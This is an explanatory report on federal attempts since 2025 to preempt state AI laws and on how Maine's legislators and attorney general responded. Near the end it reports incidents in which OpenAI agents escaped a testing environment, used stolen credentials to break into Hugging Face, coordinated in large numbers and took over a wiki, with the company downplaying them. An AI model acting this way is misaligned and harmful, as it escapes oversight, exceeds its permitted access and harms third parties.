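# Maine and federal preemption of state AI laws since 2025

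## What has Washington proposed to do about state AI laws since 2025?

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Supremacy Clause of the U.S. Constitution, which ranks the Constitution, treaties and acts of Congress above state law. Since May 2025, members of Congress, the White House and federal agencies have tried to preempt state laws on artificial intelligence or to curb them by means short of preemption. Colorado had already passed an AI law in 2024, and New York and California followed in 2025 with the country's strictest safety rules for AI developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Maine also has AI statutes, and its officials have had to decide how to respond to the federal efforts. As of November 29, 2026, Congress had written none of these efforts into law, according to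 Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### How Washington can stop a state law

Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a given subject. Courts also recognize implied preemption, when a state law conflicts with a federal statute that has no such clause, or when Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left no room for state regulation. Both kinds of preemption require a valid federal law.

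The proposals since 2025 differ mainly in what happens to state law and whether a federal rule replaces it. A ban on enforcement leaves the state statute on the books but forbids officials to act on it, and Congress need not replace it with a federal rule. A federal standard replaces the state rule with a national one, so companies still have duties, but under federal law. The standard can be a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which they may build on. A condition on federal money leaves the state law valid and enforceable, so it is not strictly preemption, but the state has to choose between keeping the law and keeping the grant. An agency can attach only conditions that Congress has authorized.

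### The 2025 moratorium

House Republicans made the first attempt to block state AI laws in May 2025, in Section 43201(c) of their budget bill. This provision, the 2025 moratorium, said that "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" for ten years any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems covered software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to materially influence or replace a human decision, so the ban would have applied to state rules on résumé screening and tenant scoring as well as chatbots.

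The exceptions were narrow. States could keep enforcing laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed its adoption, such as by streamlining permits. They could also charge reasonable, cost-based fees if they treated comparable systems alike. The House also exempted provisions that carry a criminal penalty.

The most consequential exception covered generally applicable laws, which bind everyone in a line of business whatever technology they use. A requirement under such a law would have survived if the state imposed it in the same manner on AI and on other systems with comparable functions. A ban on deceptive advertising would still have bound a company that advertised through a chatbot, while a statute written specifically for chatbots would have become unenforceable. Maine has AI-specific statutes as well as a general consumer protection statute, the Unfair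 Trade Practices Act, which its attorney general enforces. Even under the general statute, a company could have argued that the state was not treating AI "in the same manner" as older software, and courts would have had to decide what that phrase meant.

A year later, Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, criticized the moratorium's design in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), writing that it would have preempted every state AI law that was not generally applicable and put essentially nothing in their place. The same section of the budget bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI, but the money came with no duties for AI companies.

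The moratorium's sponsors used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes needed to end debate. The House passed the bill by a single vote on May 22, 2025. Senators then tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, but voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove it from the bill.

The two sides' arguments have changed little since. Supporters want one national rule because a company that offers a product nationwide could otherwise face fifty different state rules. They say the burden falls hardest on start-ups, which cannot afford to track and comply with them all.

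Opponents answer that no federal rules exist to replace the state laws that preemption would override. In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, a statement on a 2026 bill, the consumer group Public Citizen objected to leaving oversight to a federal government that "has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections."

### The FCC inquiry and the defense bill

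The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, cable and wireless networks, took up state AI laws a few months after the Senate vote. On September 30, 2025, it opened an inquiry into state and local obstacles to building communications networks and asked whether state AI laws were among them. The inquiry relied on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the commission preempt state requirements that prohibit, or have the effect of prohibiting, telecommunications service. Most AI laws fit that description poorly. A rule about how a chatbot identifies itself, for example, does not obviously prevent a company from providing telecommunications service. An inquiry also only collects comments, so the commission would have to propose and adopt something further to affect any state law. Broadband Breakfast listed the main federal attempts of the year to November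 2026 and mentioned no FCC rule against state AI laws.

On November 17, 2025, news broke that House Republican leaders were again considering preemption, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. President Trump backed the idea on social media the next day. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) describes these events for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposed the plan. The defense bill is attractive because Congress passes one every year, so a contested provision inside it can become law without a separate vote.

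The exact scope of the defense bill provision is unclear. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, described Republicans as still "shopping" language to block enforcement. Some in the party wanted to spare state laws that protect children or prevent fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Negotiators removed the provision in December 2025.

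### The December 2025 executive order

Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until Congress passed one, directed federal agencies to work against state AI laws in several ways.

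The first route is litigation. Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. Its lawyers can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

To help choose targets, the Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Trump gave Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" as an example. He said it could force models to produce false results.

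The list also affects which states can receive some federal money. The federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program gives states grants to extend high-speed internet. Under the order, a state with an "onerous" law becomes ineligible for its non-deployment funds, the part of the grant left over after the state has paid for building networks. This applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law," which leaves room for a lawsuit. The order also directs other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already has such a law could then qualify for those grants by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money.

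The FCC was also instructed to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was instructed to explain when its statute preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The theory is that a company that alters a true answer to satisfy a state is deceiving its customers, which federal law already forbids.

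Trump told his advisers to draft a preemption proposal for Congress that would leave alone otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), and on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The Federal Register text does not extend these exemptions to the task force, the Commerce list or the grant conditions, so a state child safety law could in principle still face a challenge.

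Trump's executive order does not itself cancel any state law. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, treaties and federal statutes, and a president's order can override state law only as far as one of those gives the president that power. No act of Congress lets a president set aside state AI laws. Every route in the order instead depends on a judge striking down the state law, an agency finding authority in an existing statute, or Congress passing a new one. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote four days after the signing that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws," Broadband Breakfast reported.

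The order has still affected state legislation, mostly through pressure. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee legislators gutted a bill on advanced AI models after the White House intervened, and that a broad AI liability bill in Missouri met resistance because the state could lose $900 million in broadband funding. State bills to protect children who use companion chatbots fared better.

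The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built around notices to consumers. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the lawsuits influenced the change. No court had ruled by then, so the administration's legal theories remained untested.

On July 1, 2026, later than Trump had asked, the FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC argued in its comments that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets its statute, but a court asked to block a state law would still have to decide whether that interpretation is right.

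### The March 2026 framework and the Great American AI Act draft

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its legislative framework, a set of recommendations to Congress with no legal force. It called on Congress to stop states from enforcing safety and discrimination restrictions on AI. Bloomberg Government found that technology companies and venture capitalists supported the framework, while lawmakers in the affected states opposed it. Some of those states are Republican, which helps explain why preemption has never divided Congress strictly by party.

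On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed proposal, the Great American AI Act, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It was a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The draft followed a change of mood in Washington that Bullock dates to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking capabilities, and officials who had dismissed talk of national security risks from AI began to take it seriously.

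Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft paired preemption with federal duties. It would bar states for three years from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* put it, and require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, through specified routes such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The federal duties centered on "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and licensed outside organizations would audit the developers of these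 models.

The wording on development matters for a state like Maine, where no leading AI laboratory trains its models. The preemption would have covered only the building of models and left most state rules on the deployment and use of AI in place, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The boundary is not always clear, because a state rule on what a chatbot must do for users may force a company to change how it trains the model.

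Critics focused on the mismatch between the draft's federal duties, which covered catastrophic risks from the largest models, and its preemption provision, which applied to state laws on model development generally. Bullock called the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed but judged it "net-negative as written" because of the preemption. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption provision, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

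On July 23 the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as part of the same framework. The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. It targets laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and state procurement rules. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports and to enforce the act's transparency, reporting, and outside-verification rules, with penalties of up to $1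 million per violation per day.

### The federal position at the end of 2026

By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a statute preempting state AI laws, and no court had ruled on the administration's legal theories. The task force and the FTC's proposed statement could still affect state laws. The FRONTIER Act was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

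The next House will have a Democratic majority, and Trahan has already published a new outline of the bill. The November 19 outline calls for "floor preemption," under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would be overridden. That would reverse the July version, which barred states from adding obligations in the three areas it covered. Broadband Breakfast raised the problem of who decides whether a state law is "more protective."

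On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline, but not yet the text, of a SAFE AI Act that would set federal safety requirements for frontier developers. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

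In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block the release of unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. They had published no text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relayed a Reuters report, so it is unknown how many state laws the bill would override. By November 20, Senate Democrats were debating how to set limits on AI quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

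## Which Maine laws were at stake, and what did Maine's lawmakers do?

Maine's main AI laws from 2025 and 2026 govern how people use the technology, not how companies build it. Representative Amy Kuhn, a Democrat from Falmouth and House chair of the Legislature's Judiciary Committee, sponsored five of them: LD 1727, LD 1944, LD 517, LD 2082 and LD 524. (LD stands for "Legislative Document.") Governor Janet Mills signed two of the five in June 2025, while Congress was debating the 2025 moratorium. The other three became law after President Trump signed the December 2025 executive order.

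### What the laws do

Under LD 1727, the Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade* (2025), nobody may use "an artificial intelligence chatbot or any other computer technology" in trade in a way that may lead a reasonable consumer to believe they are dealing with a human being, unless the consumer gets a clear and conspicuous notice. A breach violates the Unfair Trade Practices Act. Mills signed the bill on June 12, 2025, according to the law firm Verrill's *Maine Law Now Requires Limited Disclosures of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). It took effect on September 24, the Maine Legislature's general effective date for laws from that session.

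LD 1944, which took effect on the same day, widened a law that since 2015 has made it a crime to share a sexual image of someone without their consent in order to harass, torment or threaten. Under the Maine Legislature's *Unauthorized dissemination of certain private images*, the offense now also covers an image "created or modified" so that it appears to show the person nude or engaged in a sexual act. A person can also seek a protection order against someone who threatens to share such an image.

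LD 517 requires labels on deceptive political advertisements. It covers images, audio and video that show a candidate saying or doing something that never happened, or whose alterations would mislead a reasonable person, according to the Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026). Satire, parody and minor edits need no label. The state's ethics commission can fine violators up to five times the advertisement's cost, and the attorney general can ask a court to order compliance. The House advanced the bill 73 to 65, mostly along party lines, the Sun Journal reported. Supporters wanted to protect voters' trust in what they see, while opponents said that vague definitions and steep fines would chill political speech.

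LD 2082 restricts AI in mental health care. Licensed clinicians may use it to schedule appointments, send reminders and process bills, but not to conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or to produce treatment plans or recommendations that no clinician reviews (Maine House Democrats, *Kuhn-led legislation goes into effect*). Mills signed it on April 13, 2026, according to the Maine Legislature's bill record, *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). LD 517 and LD 2082 took effect on July 29, 2026.

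LD 524 extended Maine's crimes involving child sexual abuse material to images made or altered to show an identifiable child. According to the Maine Legislature's summary, it also covers obscene AI-generated images that appear to show a minor, even if no such child exists. Legislators passed it as an emergency measure, so it took effect immediately, on April 16, 2026.

### LD 1727 against the federal texts

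No court has ruled on how the federal texts would apply to LD 1727, so the conclusions below are interpretations of their wording.

The House version of the 2025 moratorium would probably have made LD 1727 unenforceable. LD 1727 limits how a company may use a chatbot with its customers, and the moratorium covered that kind of restriction on AI systems. Most of the moratorium's exceptions clearly do not apply, because LD 1727 does not remove legal obstacles to AI or speed its adoption, charges no fee, and carries civil rather than criminal penalties.

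It is harder to judge whether LD 1727 would have fit the exception for generally applicable laws. The state could have pointed out that the law covers "any other computer technology" as well as AI. Its definition of an AI chatbot also covers any program that simulates human conversation, which would include an old phone system that follows a fixed script. The law therefore puts the same duty on AI and on other software that does the same job, which is close to what the exception required.

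A company would have replied that a law confined to machines that pass for people is not "generally applicable." Legislators put artificial intelligence in the section's title and placed the section in a chapter called "Communications with Consumers via Artificial Intelligence." The company's argument seems slightly stronger, but a judge could have ruled either way.

The ten-year moratorium would have started when the budget bill became law. If Congress had kept it in the bill that summer, Maine might have lost the power to enforce LD 1727 before the law took effect in September. The attorney general could still have used the Unfair Trade Practices Act's general ban on deception, but the state would have had to persuade a court that hiding a chatbot's nature is a deceptive practice, which LD 1727 already establishes.

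The December 2025 executive order leaves LD 1727 in force, so the question is instead whether the law is a likely target for a federal lawsuit or for the Commerce Department's list of "onerous" laws. LD 1727 does not meet one of the two criteria for the list, that a law makes AI models "alter their truthful outputs." It requires a true statement, and only where customers might otherwise believe something false. For the same reason, it does not fit the administration's theory that some state laws force companies to deceive their customers.

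The other criterion, compelled disclosure that may violate the First Amendment, fits LD 1727 better because the law does require a disclosure. But a federal challenge on this ground looks weak, because courts have long given states more room to require plain factual statements that prevent deception in commerce than to control other kinds of speech. The administration could also argue that the law interferes with interstate commerce because it binds out-of-state companies with customers in Maine, but many consumer protection laws also bind out-of-state companies.

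The Great American AI Act draft would probably not preempt LD 1727, because it preempts only laws on the development of AI models, and LD 1727 regulates the use of chatbots. A furniture store, for example, could comply with LD 1727 by putting a line of text above its chat window, without anyone retraining a model.

Opponents of the draft doubted that companies would respect that boundary. In June 2026, 203 state legislators warned Congress that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the provision against laws its sponsors never meant to reach, according to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Their concern about the cost of defending a lawsuit is reasonable, but LD 1727 would be one of the easier state laws to defend.

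### How the other laws compare

The intimate-image law was much safer than LD 1727, even under the House moratorium. The offense is a Class D crime, which in Maine carries less than a year in jail, so the exception for criminal penalties would have covered it. The statute also never mentions AI, so someone who fakes a nude picture with ordinary editing software commits the same offense as someone who uses an image generator. This would have helped the state defend the civil protection orders, which the criminal exception might not have covered.

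The law also places no duty on AI developers, and it exempts online services for content that other people provide. Neither the executive order's criteria nor the 2026 draft's limit on development laws seems to cover it. LD 1727 and LD 1944 both respond to new uses of AI, but Maine wrote LD 1727 as a rule about chatbots and LD 1944 as an amendment to an existing crime. Under the moratorium, the state might have been able to enforce one but not the other because of that difference.

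A ban like the 2025 moratorium could have blocked LD 2082, which singles out AI. A ban on development rules would not have, because LD 2082 regulates how clinicians use a finished product. Whether a ban like the moratorium would have covered LD 517 is less clear. The Legislature's summary defines "synthetic media" by how an image changes a candidate's apparent words or conduct, not by the tool that made it, which would have helped the state argue that the law is generally applicable.

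LD 517 is most open to challenge under the First Amendment. The Maine Policy Institute, a free-market think tank in Portland, opposed the bill, arguing that it penalizes a political message for how it is made "rather than whether it is false or fraudulent." The institute noted that courts apply the strictest review to content-based rules on political speech. The law as passed partly addresses this objection, since it applies only to material likely to deceive or mislead a reasonable person. But it still compels speech in an election campaign, where the Constitution protects speakers most strongly. LD 517 is probably the Maine AI law that best fits the order's First Amendment criterion.

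### The argument in Maine

Harris Van Pate, a policy analyst at the Maine Policy Institute, argued for the moratorium in the *Bangor Daily News* on June 25, 2025, days before a Senate vote. He wrote that compliance costs often favor large companies, which can afford the lawyers, and that small businesses drive Maine's economy. Legislators across the country had already introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, by the Abundance Institute's count. Van Pate wanted a temporary halt so that Congress could write one national policy.

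His Maine example was LD 1552, a bill by Senator Mike Tipping to stop landlords from using AI or an "algorithmic device" to set rents. Tipping was targeting software such as RealPage. He told the Judiciary Committee that state law already prohibits price fixing and that landlords should not be able to get around it by using a computer service "as a middle-man."

In *Testimony in Opposition to LD 1552*, Van Pate argued that the bill would hurt the wrong people, because a company with hundreds of apartments can pay for its own market research, while someone renting out a single unit relies on free online tools. He wrote that the bill's definitions were so loose that they could cover calculators, Excel spreadsheets, Zillow's rent estimates and Google's AI summary for searches about typical rents. He added that federal antitrust law already forbids collusion between landlords. The bill would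 have punished landlords for using a tool even if they had not colluded.

The text of the bill, the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Prohibit Landlords from Setting Rents* (2025), supports much of this criticism. It required no evidence of collusion or of shared private data, so a landlord who set a rent from Zillow's estimate or Google's AI summary could well have broken the law.

Other parts of the criticism overstate what the bill would have done. An "algorithmic device" had to serve "the purpose of advising a landlord" about rent, which an ordinary calculator does not obviously do. Van Pate quoted that condition in his testimony but left it out of the newspaper article. He also told the committee that the bill would outlaw merely considering an algorithm's advice, which he called "the criminalization of thought." But the bill banned using these tools "in setting" rent, and the word "consider"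 appears only in a phrase about the rent that a landlord "may consider charging." A violation would have been an unfair trade practice, not a crime.

LD 1552 had also failed by the time Van Pate cited it. The Judiciary Committee last acted on it on May 29, nearly four weeks earlier, recommending "ought not to pass" with no minority report, according to the Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2025). Van Pate acknowledged this, and his worry about the next bill was reasonable. Still, Maine legislators rejected this overbroad AI bill without intervention from Congress. Kuhn, who was about to lead the opposition to the moratorium, co-chaired the committee that recommended against the bill.

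Van Pate wrongly described the moratorium as stopping states from enforcing "new laws or rules that explicitly target AI." The House version would also have suspended enforcement of existing AI-specific rules. It applied to "any law or regulation," as quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed it, and made no exception for laws already on the books. LD 1727 would therefore not have been exempt just because Mills had signed it two weeks before.

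The argument about small firms also applies poorly to LD 1727. A notice that a chatbot is not human costs very little, and a business that uses no chatbot has nothing to do. When Mills signed the law, Kuhn argued nearly the opposite, that transparency is a value "important to Maine's many small businesses," in the words of Maine House Democrats' *Governor signs Kuhn legislation to protect Mainers from deceptive artificial intelligence*. Van Pate's case is strongest when applied to broad, vague bills and to companies that sell in many states, but the moratorium would have treated a cheap disclosure rule the same as a sweeping ban.

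On June 27, Kuhn and 38 other state lawmakers wrote to Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, asking her to reject the moratorium. They described threats from AI and the laws Maine had just passed against some of them. Kuhn called restricting the state's power to protect consumers "dangerous" and urged Collins to oppose both the provision and the whole budget bill, according to Maine House Democrats' *39 state lawmakers sign letter calling on Sen. Collins*. The announcement also cited an Institute for Family Studies survey in which voters opposed the moratorium by three to one.

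About a fifth of Maine's 186 legislators signed the letter, so it did not represent the position of the Legislature as a whole. The announcement names only Kuhn, so the signers' parties are unknown.

### What Maine's lawmakers did next

On June 3, 2025, more than 260 state lawmakers, including at least one from Maine and every other state, wrote to Congress to oppose the moratorium, StateScoop reported. They included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. They objected that the moratorium would "cut short democratic discussion" of AI policy and could wipe out laws that states had already passed on consumer transparency, health care and government purchasing, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025).

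It is unclear whether Maine lawmakers signed the later letters. In November 2025, more than 290 lawmakers "from across the country" opposed preemption in the defense bill, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. In June 2026, 203 lawmakers from 42 states wrote against the Great American AI Act draft, but Moore's announcement does not list them.

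The executive order did not stop the Legislature from passing AI laws. LD 517, LD 2082 and LD 524 all became law within about five months of its signing, while legislators in Tennessee and Missouri faced federal pressure over broader bills. Calling this defiance would overstate it, because legislators had already carried LD 517 and LD 524 over from 2025, and all three laws are narrow. LD 524 also concerns child safety, which Trump had told his advisers not to preempt in their proposal to Congress.

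Some of the new legislation had support beyond the Democrats. LD 517 split the House largely by party, but the committee that handled LD 2082 recorded no divided report. Emergency laws such as LD 524 need two-thirds of each chamber, which Democrats could not have supplied alone. These votes are weak evidence of support for or against preemption, because a Republican who voted for LD 2082 or LD 524 may still favor a national standard.

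It is unclear whether the Commerce Department has listed a Maine law as "onerous" under the order, or whether the state has lost BEAD broadband money because of one. A listing would put at risk only the non-deployment funds in Maine's BEAD grant.

Mills signed LD 1727, LD 1944 and LD 2082. Her administration also supported LD 2082 in committee through testimony from Kristina Lunner, deputy commissioner of the state's Department of Professional and Financial Regulation. These actions show support for particular AI laws but don't establish Mills's position on federal preemption, because a governor can sign a state chatbot law in the absence of a federal rule and still prefer that Congress write one.

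## What has Attorney General Frey argued?

Aaron Frey, a Democrat who has been Maine's attorney general since 2019, signed four joint documents on federal preemption between May 2025 and September 2026. He appears to have made no public statement of his own, so the joint documents are the best evidence of his position.

### Why preemption affects the attorney general

A federal ban on enforcing state AI laws would directly bind the attorney general's office, which enforces LD 1727, the chatbot disclosure law, through the Unfair Trade Practices Act. If the Justice Department challenged a Maine law under the December 2025 executive order, the office would have to defend that law.

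Preemption could also make older consumer laws harder to enforce. In a filing to the FCC, Frey and his colleagues warned that companies might use AI as a defense in consumer protection cases. They listed Maine among the states already challenging "AI-enabled information services, such as social media," and cited a 2023 lawsuit against Meta. If that defense succeeded in such a suit, Frey's office would lose far more than the power to enforce a few new statutes.

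### The two letters against a moratorium

Forty attorneys general signed the letter of May 16, 2025, opposing the moratorium that the House passed six days later. Two Democrats, Phil Weiser of Colorado and Charity Clark of Vermont, led the effort with two Republicans, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and John Formella of New Hampshire. The Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025) counts these four and 36 others. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025) gives a total of 39, perhaps leaving out Illinois itself.

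The attorneys general told House leaders that the moratorium would stop states from preventing known harms and deprive consumers of reasonable protections, according to State AG Report's *Bipartisan AGs*, which counted only 37 signers. They added that AI would go largely unregulated because Congress had not acted. Skrmetti said combined state and federal efforts had been "at best, barely enough to protect consumers from Big Tech."

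By November 25, 2025, House Republicans were considering using the defense bill to pass preemption, and 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders to oppose it. The attorneys general of New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah led the letter, according to their national association (NAAG, 2025). In *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*, the law firm Cohen Seglias counts 22 Democrats, 11 Republicans and three independents among the signers.

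News reports and announcements give different totals for the signers here too. A Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2025) gave 35 states and the District of Columbia, while Connecticut's attorney general announced 37 signers. The names in the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul Pushes Back on Potential State AI Law Ban* (2025) add up to 36 signers, from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

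The November signers warned of dangers such as scam callers posing as grandchildren and chatbots that encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations with children. They cited state laws against AI tools that mislead voters, place scam calls or deceive consumers about products. Some of these examples are weak evidence against a moratorium like the House's, because fraud is illegal with or without AI, and the House version exempted generally applicable laws and criminal penalties.

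The signers' argument about speed is better. They argued that states can respond quickly to new risks, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban*. Older statutes may not fit something as new as a chatbot that acts as a child's friend. The signers objected to blocking state laws with no federal protection to replace them, but they did not reject federal rules. They asked Congress to work with the states on "a substantive effort," as quoted in MLex's *State AI law ban would put US behind, AGs tell Congress* (2025).

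### The comments to the FCC

On December 17, 2025, six days after President Trump signed the executive order, Frey and the attorneys general of 21 other states and the District of Columbia filed comments in an inquiry that the FCC had opened in September. Two of them, from Tennessee and Utah, were Republicans. Business groups had used the inquiry to urge the FCC to preempt state AI laws.

Weiser, Mayes, Bonta and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply Comments of the States* that the commission had no such power. The only authority the FCC had cited was Section 253, which concerns telecommunications. Federal law defines telecommunications as carrying a user's information between points without changing it. The attorneys general argued that a chatbot is an "information service" because it creates and transforms information, and that the FCC cannot regulate such services. They also cited *Mozilla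 v. FCC*, a 2019 appeals court decision under which the commission cannot preempt state law in any area it lacks the authority to regulate.

The attorneys general also argued that FCC preemption would fail even if Section 253 covered AI. Courts have required proof that a state rule actually or effectively prohibits service, and the FCC had neither named a state law that did so nor defined AI. They read the Supreme Court's decisions as requiring Congress to speak clearly before an agency can displace state power on this scale. If the FCC could preempt every rule about the use of AI, they wrote, it could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer for filing a brief with invented citations.

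INCOMPAS, a trade association of communications companies, had told the FCC that companies use AI to detect spam, route calls and serve customers, so limiting AI could also limit telephone service. The attorneys general replied that INCOMPAS was confusing the use of software with the provision of a telecommunications service. That reply is strong for LD 1727, because a telephone company can tell customers that they are talking to a machine and still connect their calls, but it would be weaker for a state law that banned AI from routing calls.

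The comments defend the kind of law that Maine had passed. The attorneys general listed "basic disclosures when consumers are interacting with specific kinds of AI" among legitimate state interests. The accompanying footnote cites laws and bills from Utah, California, Hawaii, Illinois, Idaho and Indiana, but not Maine's LD 1727, which had been in force since September. Several other footnotes cite Weiser's speeches and writing. The omission and these citations suggest that Colorado did much of the drafting and that Maine did little of it.

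In the comments Frey signed, the attorneys general asked the FCC to "stand down" and let Congress decide first what federal preemption, if any, is appropriate. A supporter of a single national standard could have signed the same text, so Frey's signature does not show that he opposes preemption by Congress.

Attorneys general made a very similar argument in *Docket 25 276 Reply Comments* (2026), filed in a second FCC proceeding. In that proceeding, the commission had issued a notice of proposed rulemaking, which is a later stage than an inquiry. It is unclear whether Maine joined the filing.

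### From opposing a ban to asking for regulation

The letter of September 23, 2026, went further than the earlier documents. New York Attorney General Letitia James led 26 attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate the most advanced AI systems immediately. They addressed it to House Speaker Mike Johnson, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Democratic leaders Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists Maine as a signer, along with 23 other states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. The headline of ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) does not count New York.

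The attorneys general were responding to a series of security incidents more than to a particular preemption bill. On July 16, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and tools, reported an attack by an unknown party. Within a week, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face.

*Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) gives the fullest account of the letter. The signers accused OpenAI of failing to monitor the agents adequately and then playing down what had happened. They wrote that outside researchers had found more than 1,200 OpenAI agents working together as early as May, and that the company disclosed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after news reports. They added that Anthropic, Meta and at least one Chinese laboratory had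 since reported similar incidents. They blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching a goal and can lead it to act recklessly to reach it.

They asked Congress for several things:

- expert-led federal oversight of safety testing
- government investigations of AI incidents, with public findings
- safety leaders who can make critical decisions without pressure for profit
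- international cooperation on the pace of AI development
- a ban on preempting state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules

In 2025 the attorneys general had mainly asked Congress and the FCC not to block state laws. They now also wanted federal regulation and conceded that state law alone was not enough. They wrote that they were already using state law against AI laboratories, but that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters." A state can sue a company after its AI agents break into someone else's computers, but it is poorly placed to supervise tests at laboratories in other states or negotiate with foreign governments.

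The letter cites state laws from California, New York and Illinois. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents to the state. Since the main AI laws in Maine do not regulate developers, Frey was mostly defending other states' power to regulate them, along with Maine's freedom to do so later.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would meet only part of the attorneys general's last demand, because it would let them enforce some federal rules but would also preempt some state rules. The "floor preemption" in Trahan's November outline comes closer to meeting that demand.

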